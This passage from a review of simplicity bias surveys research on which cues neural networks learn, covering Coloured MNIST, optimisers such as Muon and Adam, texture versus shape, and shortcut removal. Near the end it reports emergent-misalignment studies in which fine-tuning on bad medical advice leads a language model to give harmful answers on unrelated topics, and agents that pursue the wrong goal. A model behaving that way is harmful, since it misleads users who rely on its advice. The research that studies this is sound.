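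This is only an estimate. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that a prequential code describes only labels, not weights. They prove that the excess is still an upper bound, on average, on the description length of the trained weights when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) notes that the whole prequential code is also only an upper bound on the combined complexity of the data and the model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the difference between two upper bounds is not generally an upper bound. In their comparison, the prequential estimate was typically several times longer than a more rigorous code, though the two correlated well.

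Errors of this size would change the prediction of when a network switches cues. If the estimates for colour and shape in the example above were both three times too high, correcting them would move the predicted switch to the shape rule from 10,000 examples to about 3,300.

### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their theory on a version of Coloured MNIST. The network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. Each image belongs to one of two groups, called environments. In one environment, red goes with the higher digits and green with the lower ones, and in the other the colours are reversed.

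Some versions also have a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the right edge. Each environment has its own bank of random watermark patterns. A watermark reveals the environment, and therefore how to interpret the colour, but it doesn't reveal the label by itself. To use this cue fully, a network must memorise which patterns belong to which environment, so a larger bank makes the cue more complex.

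They used two scenarios:

- In Scenario A, three quarters of the images come from one environment, and there is no informative watermark. Colour gives the right label 75 percent of the time, while the digit always does. Relying on colour therefore costs about 0.81 extra bits per example.
- In Scenario B, the environments are equally common, so colour alone is useless. Marty and colleagues also flip 15 percent of the labels and choose colours to match the flipped labels. The digit is then right only 85 percent of the time, at a cost of about 0.61 extra bits per example, but colour and watermark together predict every label.

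To predict the switching points, they trained separate networks on data in which only one type of cue was informative and measured the cost of each. They included partly trained networks, since a network may learn the rough shape of the digits before their finer details. They then trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers on the full task, using datasets of many sizes. To find out which cue a network used, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

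In Scenario A, networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit when they had more. In Scenario B, they relied on the digit at intermediate sizes and on the watermark at larger ones. More data therefore stopped networks from relying on colour, a simple shortcut, but led them to rely on the watermark, a complex one. If a task contains both kinds of shortcut, a medium-sized dataset may work best, since it can be large enough to rule out the simple shortcut but too small for networks to adopt the complex one.

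Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks. As the theory predicts, the network switched to the digit earlier when the colours were noisier, and switched to the watermark later when there were more watermarks. Across all versions, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which the correlation alone does not show, since it could be high even if every prediction were too high by the same factor.

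### When more data doesn't help

The theory implies that when two cues predict the labels equally well, more data never makes the more complex cue preferable. On a diagonal dataset, the colour rule and the shape rule both get every label right, so neither needs extra bits per example. Using the figures from the worked example, the colour rule takes 100 bits in total and the shape rule takes 2,000, whether there are ten thousand images or ten million.

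But the theory doesn't explain why one cue has a shorter description than another, which is the original question restated. As in the comparison of solution volumes, the data cancel out, and the preference depends entirely on the network.

Cues can also be equally predictive without always agreeing, as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments. In their setup with two cues that are each right 90 percent of the time, the optimal classifier combines them and reaches about 92 percent accuracy. A large enough dataset would justify a rule that uses both cues, but the improvement per example is small.

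A few counterexamples are enough to break a tie. If colour is wrong in 1 percent of examples and shape is always right, the colour rule needs about 0.08 extra bits per example. Shape then makes up its 1,900-bit disadvantage after about 23,500 examples, about 235 of which are counterexamples. If colour is wrong in only 0.1 percent, the switch takes about 167,000 examples, including about 167 counterexamples. It takes fewer counterexamples because each one adds more bits when the rule is almost always right, but collecting them takes about seven times as much data.

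Experiments with binary inputs support the idea that even rare counterexamples to a shortcut can eventually affect what a network learns. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024, *Complexity Matters*) trained small networks on strings in which a simple shortcut usually agreed with a more complex core cue. The networks learned the core cue more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable. Reliability had little effect up to a threshold, above which learning time rose sharply. But with unlimited new examples, the networks eventually learned the core cue perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with it 99 percent of the time.

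With limited data, a network can still rely on the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that enough data to learn an XOR cue on its own can be too little when a correlated linear shortcut is present.

Shah and colleagues' experiment with an imperfect simple cue is a harder test of the compression account. Even with 40,000 training examples, their networks kept using this cue, which was at most 95 percent accurate, instead of a perfect but more complex one. Correcting a 5 percent error rate takes at least 0.1 bits per label, or 4,000 bits over the whole dataset. If the account is right, the complex cue must take at least 4,000 more bits to describe than the simple one. Measuring both description lengths with prequential coding would show whether it does.

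### Separable cues and training time

Marty and colleagues compare rules that each use a separate type of cue, so their theory predicts an abrupt switch from one cue to another. Real networks switched more gradually and used a mixture of cues around the switching point. A rule that combines cues might meet the theory's criterion better than any of the rules they compared. This problem is probably greater in natural images, where cues such as outline and texture are hard to separate and each may be only partly predictive.

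The close match between theory and experiment is also limited evidence about the cause of simplicity bias. Marty and colleagues define a cue's complexity by how many examples a network needs to learn it. They show that how a network learns each cue alone predicts which one it will use when both are available. This is useful, but we would expect much the same result if the speed account were true. Estimates based on the smallest successful network have a similar weakness. A separate test of the abundance account would replace the prequential estimate with a measurement of solution volume and check whether that measurement predicts the same switching points.

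The theory also leaves out training time. Marty and colleagues trained each network until its performance stopped improving, and each pass through a larger dataset takes more gradient steps. Networks trained on larger datasets therefore had more opportunity to learn a slow-to-learn cue, as well as more evidence for it.

Paren (2026) varied data size and training time separately in *Sometimes less is more*. Each cue was the parity of a hidden half of a bit string. Longer strings make a parity less available, and random errors make it less predictive. In one experiment, an 8-bit cue with a predictivity of 0.85 competed with another cue whose length and predictivity varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both a fully connected network and a Transformer learned to use the better cue in every case, as the compression account predicts. But the Transformer's training time increased with data size.

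When Paren kept training time fixed, more data could lower the Transformer's accuracy. On a single, perfectly predictive 18-bit parity, the Transformer reached 75.7 percent accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps with 8,000 training examples, but only 50.1 percent with 80,000. The network trained on the larger set hadn't fit even its training data. With 100,000 steps on the same 80,000 examples, it reached 100 percent. A complex cue may therefore be the shortest description of a large dataset and still go unused because training stops too soon.

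## Experiments that change the optimiser

The cue a network learns can change with the length of training, even when the data stay the same. Changing the optimiser gives a sharper test of whether solution volume alone determines the cue. The solution set depends only on the data, the loss and the architecture, so if these and the distribution of starting weights stay fixed, each cue's solution volume stays fixed too. If networks then learn colour under one optimiser and shape under another, the difference must come from how training moves through parameter space.

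The identity that Scherlis and Belrose use makes this precise. The odds of ending with colour instead of shape equal the volume ratio times the density ratio, which is the part that training contributes. For two optimisers A and B, the volume ratio cancels:

odds under A / odds under B = density ratio under A / density ratio under B

The comparison isolates the effect of training but doesn't show how large the volume ratio is. Real comparisons isolate that effect less well, because researchers often use different step sizes, stopping points and amounts of weight decay for each optimiser. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, so it affects which solutions training can settle on.

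### How Muon changes the order of learning

A layer's weights and their gradient are both matrices. Singular value decomposition splits the gradient into components, each linking a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with a strength called the singular value. Gradient descent changes the weights along each component in proportion to its strength. Muon sets all the non-zero strengths to roughly 1 before taking a step, so a weak component changes the weights about as much as a strong one.

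Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) analysed spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon without momentum, in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. In a linear model, gradient descent learned the dominant components of the data first, while spectral gradient descent learned all components at the same rate until each reached its final value.

The contrast is greater in a two-layer linear network that starts near zero. Dragutinović and colleagues give the equations for a component whose final strength is s:

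- Under gradient descent, its strength σ grows at the rate 2σ(s − σ).
- Under spectral descent, σ = min(t², s) at time t.

Suppose two components have final strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at 0.001. By time 2, gradient descent has learned more than 99.9 percent of the stronger component but only 5 percent of the weaker one. Spectral descent finishes learning the weaker component at time 1, when both have reached a strength of 1, and the stronger one at time 2.

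This theory explains the order of learning, but gradient descent and spectral descent end with the same strengths. It also explains little about cues that always agree. In the earlier linear example, every training input was y(3, 1), where the first number was the shortcut cue and the second the core cue. Spectral descent treats components equally, but both cues belong to a single component, so it moves along the same line as gradient descent and reaches the same unbalanced weights, (0.3, 0.1).

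Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Starting from zero, it reaches weights of (0.25, 0.25), so the shortcut contributes 75 percent of the output instead of 90 percent. The model still follows the shortcut when the cues conflict, but by a smaller margin.

### Faint and bright pixels

Dragutinović and colleagues tested full Muon on images of handwritten digits, each with one extra pixel whose position indicated the label. This is a diagonal dataset with ten classes. They trained a small convolutional network for ten epochs in batches of 64 images, then tested it on digits without the pixel and on digits with the pixel in the position for a different label.

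With SGD, the network relied on the digit for most of training, and at the end it still followed the digit more often than the pixel when the two conflicted. With Muon, it began using the pixel earlier and ended up following it more often than the digit. The SGD result held when training was extended to 100 epochs. Under either optimiser, linear classifiers could read both cues from the last hidden layer throughout training, so both networks represented both cues but differed in how much they used each.

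Dragutinović and colleagues varied the pixel's intensity, which was 1 by default. SGD gave better accuracy on digits alone when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. They attribute this to SGD concentrating on whichever cue is stronger in the data, which is the digit when the pixel is faint. When the pixel is bright enough to be the stronger cue, Muon's more even learning helps the network to use the digit as well.

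They found a similar reversal when only 90 or 95 percent of the training images contained the pixel. They used images with conflicting cues in this experiment because networks trained with each of the optimisers classified digits alone almost perfectly.

These comparisons use each network's peak accuracy during training. Finding that peak requires test images without the shortcut, which someone unaware of the shortcut would not have. The Muon runs also used a weight decay of 0.1, but the description of the set-up mentions none for SGD. Because the linear theory predicts the same final strengths for both optimisers, it can't explain why the two led to different cue preferences. Dragutinović and colleagues treat the theory as a mental model for the nonlinear network, and it can support little more than that.

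The bright-pixel result does fit what Vasudeva and colleagues found with Muon on Coloured MNIST. Colour matched the digit in 99 percent of their training images and accounted for the dominant components of the image data. Networks trained with Muon did better on images with the opposite colour, especially early in training, than those trained with two comparison methods that differed mainly in how they scaled each step.

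Whether Muon learns features evenly may also depend on the batch size. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that spectral descent learns features in parallel when each step uses the whole dataset, but that noise from small batches makes it learn the strongest features first. The theoretical contrast between Muon and SGD could therefore shrink or disappear in ordinary training, though it persisted in the pixel experiment with batches of 64.

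Two optimisers can also find different solutions when both fit the training data perfectly. Dragutinović and colleagues gave a linear network seven input formats and seven output formats for the same simple mapping, but trained it on only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD found a shared solution that worked for the unseen pairings, while spectral descent found a more complex one that memorised the training pairings separately and did badly on the rest.

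SGD had a similar advantage in a small Transformer that had to count around a ring of eight numbers in steps of different sizes. But the advantage disappeared with cross-entropy loss, layer normalisation or the usual feed-forward layers, so it may not carry over to standard Transformers.

### Adam and simple cues

Networks often rely less on simple cues under Adam than under SGD. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this with points in a plane. One class formed a cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent and uses both coordinates. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary that uses only the horizontal coordinate under gradient descent, and a bent one under sign descent. The vertical coordinate produces a smaller gradient, but sign descent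 uses only the gradient's sign. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a loss that never levels off.

They then trained networks on digits with a small coloured patch, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. When they swapped the colours at test time, the network trained with SGD scored 66.6 percent and the one trained with Adam scored 86 percent. A network that followed only the patch would have got every image wrong, so both used the digit to some extent. But the SGD score is hard to interpret, because always answering "one or two" would also score about two thirds unless the test classes were equal in size.

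They also used a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the digit matched the label 95 percent of the time and the photograph always matched it. The table gives accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of digit and photograph.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Photograph only | 1.66% | 20.63% |
| Digit and photograph, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.04% | 84.66% |

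Adam helped the network learn about the photographs, but its score of 14 percent was still very poor. The network usually followed the digit when the digit and photograph conflicted. The large improvement after retraining the last layer shows that both networks represented the photographs much better than their answers suggested.

The effect was stronger on strings of bits, where a simple cue was right about 90 percent of the time and a complex cue was always right. Vasudeva and colleagues compared networks with similar training loss and found that SGD reached 89.58 percent accuracy, about what the simple cue alone would give, while Adam reached 97.87 percent. Adam also did better than SGD on the worst-scoring groups in Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

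These results do not show that Adam generally reduces reliance on shortcuts. In the pixel experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam could do worse than SGD. Shah and colleagues and Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks with Adam, and those networks still strongly preferred the simplest cue. The optimiser can change how strongly a network prefers a cue, but a large enough difference between the cues seems to outweigh the optimiser's effect.

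### Sharpness-aware minimisation

To find flat minima, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance uphill on the loss surface, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, found that SAM also helps networks represent cues that SGD learns poorly.

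They trained networks on four datasets with two labelled cues each, then measured how well a linear classifier fitted to the last layer could identify each cue. They defined the harder cue as the one with the higher error after SGD training. The table gives the average error for that cue over four runs.

| Dataset | Harder cue | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% |
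| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% |

On CelebA, but not on Waterbirds, the improvement is large compared with the variation between runs. SAM usually improved the easier cue too. The harder cue is not always the core cue. On Waterbirds, it was the background, which is usually the shortcut.

Springer and colleagues explain the improvement without referring to flatness. In a small model with a linear cue and a spiral cue, they found that SAM gives the training examples more equal influence and reduces the effective step size for cues the network has already learned well. Both effects give the network more opportunity to learn the other cue, which is close to a remedy for gradient starvation. But the classifiers test what a network represents, so the results don't show that SAM changes which cue the network follows.

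### Blocking directions that a network has already used

David Yunis's thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, describes a more forceful intervention. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, where networks normally ignore the photographs, and proceeded in rounds:

1. Train the network until it fits the data.
2. Find the three strongest input directions in each weight matrix except the last, using singular value decomposition.
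3. Start again with new random weights, and remove those directions from both the weights and the gradients throughout training.
4. Repeat with three more directions each time, for up to 50 rounds.

In the early rounds, swapping the digits between classes caused nearly 100 percent error, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In later rounds, swapping the digits caused less than 50 percent error and swapping the photographs caused more than 70 percent. The networks had come to rely on the photographs, but were somewhat less accurate on ordinary test images. Muon alone didn't cause this shift, and neither did a version of the method that treated each weight matrix as one long list of numbers.

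This is good evidence that the leading directions carry the simple cue, but the method changes more than the optimiser. Removing an input direction from the first layer is equivalent to deleting that pattern from every image, so it also stops training from reaching some solutions, including many that use the digit. Yunis notes that the networks were eventually forced to use the photographs because the digit signal had been destroyed. We can't tell from this experiment whether the networks had ignored the photographs because solutions that use them occupy little volume or because those solutions are learned slowly.

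The method's advantage shrank on a larger task. Yunis trained ResNet-18s on ten ImageNet classes, then tested how well a linear classifier could label CIFAR-100 images from the combined representations of ten networks. Networks trained with the blocking method reached 30.4 percent accuracy, against 29.8 percent for networks that differed only in their random weights. The blocked networks' representations were at least as similar to one another as those of the ordinary networks, perhaps because the blocked networks had rediscovered the same features in a different arrangement. Directly penalising similarity between the networks' representations worked better, reaching 35.7 percent.

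There was no clear advantage of this kind in language modelling. Yunis trained groups of six small Transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Ordinary groups had a loss of 7.68, and groups trained with various methods to increase diversity had losses between 7.65 and 7.72. These larger experiments measured performance on new data, not the use of particular cues, so they are only indirect evidence about cue choice.

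### Optimisers and the volume account

Scherlis and Belrose offer a way to reconcile the volume hypothesis with differences between optimisers. They suggest that adaptive optimisers such as Adam partly undo the mapping that makes simple functions abundant, because these methods approximate natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much it changes the network's behaviour rather than how much it changes the weights.

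Simple functions fill a large share of parameter space, which makes an optimiser more likely to find them. This advantage would shrink if the optimiser measured distance by how much the network's behaviour changes. Similarly, a random dart is more likely to hit Greenland on a world map that enlarges it, but not if points are chosen evenly on the globe. If Adam is closer than SGD to measuring distance by behaviour, it would favour simple cues less than SGD does, which is what Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues found.

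The same argument could also apply to the pixel experiment, although Scherlis and Belrose don't discuss Muon. A network needs unusually large weights to use a faint cue, so digit solutions might have the larger volume when the pixel is faint, and pixel solutions might have it when the pixel is bright. In both cases SGD would favour the solutions with the larger volume, and Muon would favour them less strongly. Nobody appears to have measured these volumes.

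SAM is harder to reconcile with the argument. Scherlis and Belrose place it at the opposite end from adaptive optimisers, which implies that SAM should prefer simple cues more strongly, but Springer and colleagues found that it improved the representation of harder ones. The conflict is limited so far, because the evidence concerns how well networks represent the harder cues and not whether they use them.

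At an intensity of 1, SGD favoured the digit and Muon favoured the pixel, although the volume ratio was the same for both, ignoring their difference in weight decay. If digit solutions have the larger volume, Muon's density ratio must have outweighed the volume ratio, and if pixel solutions do, SGD's must have. So the claim that volume matters more than density at the end of training fails for at least one of the two optimisers on this task. This argument assumes that each trained network is either a digit solution or a pixel solution, which is only roughly true of networks that use both.

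The hypothesis predicts which cue an optimiser will tend to learn only if the measure of volume is specified in advance. If each optimiser can be said to sample the same solutions by its own measure, some measure will fit any change of cue. For SGD, the natural measure is the initialisation distribution. Random sampling on a small version of the pixel task could find the intensity at which digit and pixel solutions have equal volume, and SGD should switch cues near that intensity. If adaptive optimisers only weaken the influence of volume, their odds of learning either cue should be closer to even than SGD's on both sides of that intensity. A consistent bias towards the cue with less volume would count against this explanation.

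In Mingard and colleagues' earlier comparison, estimated volume broadly predicted which labellings training found under both SGD and Adam. But differences between optimisers too small to show in that comparison could still decide between two cues whose labellings both have fairly large volumes. Volume may therefore play a more modest role. It might explain why networks on the nine-cell grid rarely learn labellings that match neither cue in some cells, while the optimiser helps determine which of the two cues they follow.

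## Cue choice in natural images, language models and agents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers planted or generated the competing cues. In ordinary photographs, researchers don't control how well each cue predicts the label, so a network may prefer a cue because it is easier to learn or because it is more informative. The best-known preference learned from natural images is for texture over shape, reported in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers still disagree about whether this preference is real.

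### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. A network's answer shows whether it followed shape ("cat") or texture ("elephant").

They made 1,280 such images in 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked one of 16 category icons. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9 percent for people, 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 percent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 percent for VGG-16.

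Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81 percent. The architecture can therefore learn shape, but this doesn't explain the original preference for texture, because any theory of cue choice would predict that networks stop using a cue that no longer indicates the class.

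ImageNet is also very different from a diagonal dataset. One network in the study processed only 9 × 9 pixels at a time, too few for most shapes. Its top five predictions included the right class for 70.0 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 10.0 percent when it was trained and tested on the repainted ones. Local detail is very informative in ImageNet, which may be partly why networks prefer texture.

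### Problems with the conflict test

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many of the conflict images are hard to interpret. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. On the conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures.

Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the networks are allowed to give. When convolutional networks could choose from all of their classes, they named the shape 4 percent of the time on average and the texture 21 percent. When Kim and colleagues restricted the answers to the test's own categories, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. The shape bias calculated from these averages rises from 16 to 40 percent, although the networks and images are the same. This ratio also doesn't measure how well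 a network recognises either cue, since accuracies of 8 and 2 percent give the same score as 80 and 20.

Kim and colleagues therefore built REFINED-BIAS, a set of 6,000 images that each show a single cue, such as the shape of an hourglass or the texture of a strawberry. They score a network by how highly it ranks the correct class among all its classes. Texture accounts for 0.49 of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score on these images, compared with 0.77 in the conflict test.

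This is a good test of what a network can recognise, but it can't replace the conflict test because the cues are never in conflict. A network may recognise hourglasses by shape and strawberries by texture equally well, and still classify by texture whenever the two cues conflict.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make different criticisms in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The textures in the conflict images contain pieces of shape and colour, and they cover the background as well as the object. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have prompted them to answer by shape.

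They weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and recorded how much of its accuracy each network kept. This measures how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue, rather than which cue a network follows when cues conflict. Cutting a picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts overall shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts local shape. An edge-preserving filter smooths away fine texture, and greyscale removes colour. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

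The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but one was trained with a basic procedure and the other with a modern one that uses more data augmentation and regularisation. CLIP is a Vision Transformer trained to match images with captions.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
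| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training can reduce this dependence. They also found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

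The comparison between shape and texture is less secure because it depends on the size of the shuffled pieces. The basic ResNet-50 lost 72 percent of its accuracy to the finer shuffle but only 17 percent to the coarser one, less than the 21 percent it lost to the texture filter. The alterations also differed in strength. In a check with nearly the same settings, the filter left about half of the texture by Burgert and colleagues' measures, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

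*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, from July 2026, tries to correct for this. It estimates how much each alteration damages the differences between categories, using hand-designed image features instead of a trained network. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage is

SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

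where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. The experiments used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and a smooth spatial distortion to weaken shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy to blur, which suggests that they depend more on texture after all.

This comparison is fairer, but it assumes that the hand-designed features lose information at about the same rate as the features a network uses. Blur also softens the edges that define shape, and a representative setting reduced one of the study's two shape measures to 57 percent of its original value. Whether ImageNet networks rely more on shape or on texture therefore still depends on how researchers remove each one.

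Conflict and removal tests can also disagree when both are accurate. In the earlier linear example, the model trained from zero weights follows the shortcut whenever the cues conflict, so the conflict test shows a complete preference for the shortcut. But if we remove either cue, the other still gives the right answer. Accuracy stays at 100 percent, so the removal test shows no dependence on either cue.

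An off-diagonal sample tests which cue a network follows when cues conflict, so the original texture result is the closest ImageNet counterpart to the colour preference, despite the flaws in its images. None of these studies measured flatness or solution volume, so they show only which cue a network uses.

### Frequency shortcuts

Shape and texture are human categories, and networks may divide images up differently. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a network uses to recognise a particular class.

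Networks that are trained to fit a curve usually learn its low frequencies first. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) tests whether image classifiers do the same. It uses four synthetic datasets with four classes each. In each dataset, one class contains frequencies from a single band, while the others contain frequencies from three or four bands. The single band is the lowest in one dataset, the highest in another, and in between in the other two.

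A ResNet-18 learned the single-band class first in every dataset, even when that class contained only the highest frequencies. The class was easy to learn because it was distinctive, not because its detail was coarse. Wang and colleagues found something similar in a ten-class version of ImageNet, where networks quickly learned zebras, whose photographs have unusually strong middle and high frequencies.

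Teney and colleagues measured complexity by frequency, meaning how rapidly a network's output changes as its input changes. This is different from the frequencies within an image. A rule that detects fine stripes can be a simple function of the pixels, so a preference for texture is compatible with simplicity bias.

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) extended the search to networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their method tries random portions of the frequency spectrum, keeps those that give the lowest loss for a class, and divides them more finely to search again. Each of six stages samples 60 percent of the remaining frequencies, leaving about 5 percent at the end. A class counts as subject to a shortcut if the network recognises more than a chosen share of its images from those frequencies alone.

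Both convolutional networks and transformers had such classes. The networks generally did better on these classes than on others when tested on photographs, with or without added noise, blur or simulated weather. They did worse on them when tested on cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions, which preserve less of the original texture. A frequency shortcut can therefore improve results on one test of generalisation and hurt them on another.

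The number of shortcuts found depends on the search method. On the ten-class version of ImageNet, the newer method found strong shortcuts for six classes, while the 2023 method found them for two. If a network can classify images using only a few frequencies, those frequencies are sufficient, but the network may not depend on them when the whole image is available.

The newer count may include some false positives as well, because it does not account for how often images from other classes receive the same label after filtering. At a threshold of 90 percent, only "window screen" still qualified. A ResNet-18 recognised 66 percent of the full photographs in this class but 94 percent of the filtered ones, perhaps because filtering makes many kinds of picture look like a mesh.

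### Removing one shortcut among several

Natural images often contain more than one shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this using UrbanCars, a dataset made from pieces of real photographs. The task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow, each match the type of car in 95 percent of the training images.

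A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 97.6 percent on images with the same mix of cues as its training images. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points when only the second object was, and 69.2 points when both were.

The two shortcuts were equally predictive, but the network learned the background first. After one epoch, its answers matched the background in 82.6 percent of balanced validation images and the second object in 60.6 percent. After two epochs, both figures were about 71 percent. This order fits the speed account, though the background also covers much more of the picture than the second object does.

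Methods that suppressed one shortcut often did worse on the other. For example, when domain-independent training was given labels for the second object, the accuracy lost to a misleading background rose from 15.4 to 36.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues interpret such changes as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut.

Alavi (2026) offers another explanation in *Peel, Don't Whack*, using a linear model in which each cue adds a fixed weight to the score of the class it supports. Suppose the car has a weight of 1, the second object 2.5 and the background 3. If only the background is misleading, the correct class wins by 3.5 to 3. If the network stops using the second object, the correct class loses by 1 to 3 because the network has lost a shortcut that happened to be helping, while the background's weight is unchanged.

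The UrbanCars results fit this explanation well. After ordinary training, accuracy was 82.2 percent when only the background was misleading and 28.8 percent when the second object was misleading too. After domain-independent training with labels for the second object, the figures were 58.1 and 58.4 percent. The second object had stopped affecting the answer, so accuracy fell where it had been helping and rose where it had been misleading. A larger gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a network relies more on the other shortcut.

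Alavi tested the idea on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Replacing the backgrounds at random during training lowered accuracy on photographs in which only the watermark was misleading, from 97.3 to 93.5 percent. But it raised accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of cues from 66.5 to 93.4 percent, and randomising both shortcuts raised that accuracy to 98.2 percent.

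Networks sometimes replace one shortcut with another. When Scimeca and colleagues made colour uninformative, networks that would otherwise have used colour relied on scale instead. This can't happen in the version of Alavi's model with imperfect cues, because each cue is wrong independently of the others and so gets its own weight. On a diagonal dataset, the cues compete to predict the same labels, and removing the preferred cue leaves error that another can reduce.

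When a deep network has many shortcuts, removal tests can also miss each one, as in the linear example. Alavi gave a network eight redundant shortcuts and randomised them one at a time. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts, because the other seven kept the answers the same. A test that measured changes in the strength of the network's output found all eight.

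Li and colleagues also found an unintended shortcut in ImageNet, where many photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, and the network often classified the images as cartons. Versions of CLIP also recognised more cartons when the watermark was present.

The evidence that fixing other shortcuts makes networks rely more on the watermark is weak, however. Retraining the last layer on repainted images to reduce the use of texture increased the watermark's effect on accuracy for the carton class from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so this 6-point increase is a difference of three images.

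### Language models

There is less evidence from language models, and most of it concerns behaviour. Alavi's one language experiment tested remedies for shortcuts in judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on sentences rewritten in 12 ways raised accuracy from 59.0 to 64.7 percent on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on superficial sentence patterns. This result gives little evidence about why the model had learned those patterns.

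*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering et al., 2021) bears more directly on cue choice. It measures how easily a cue can be extracted, using a description length similar to Marty and colleagues'. The easier the core cue was to extract compared with the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed to learn it during fine-tuning. This connects cue choice to what a model already represents, but the paper doesn't measure how many weight settings use each cue.

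Soligo, Turner and colleagues come closer to such a measurement in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. Fine-tuning a language model on harmful answers about one subject, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers about unrelated subjects too. The training data fit both a narrow rule (give bad medical advice) and a general one (give bad advice), just as the diagonal dataset fits both a colour rule and a shape rule.

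Ordinary fine-tuning tended to produce the general rule. The researchers obtained the narrow one by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. The general solution had a lower loss than the narrow one for weight changes of the same size, and its loss rose less when the researchers perturbed the weights.

Both findings are what the abundance account would predict if it favours the general solution. Small weight changes are more probable than large ones under a bell-shaped distribution centred on the pretrained model, and a solution that tolerates disturbance has more low-loss settings around it. But both findings, like the flatness measurements for colour and orientation, come from comparing individual solutions from different training objectives, not total volumes.

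Pretraining also changes which volume of parameter space is relevant. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a great deal, so it makes more sense to compare solutions near those weights than across the distribution of random initial weights. A rule that is rare among random networks could be common near a pretrained one.

### Agents that follow colour or shape

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions, and the rewards can fit more than one goal, just as labels can fit more than one cue. In an earlier experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they usually went to the gem, which suggests that they preferred colour over shape.

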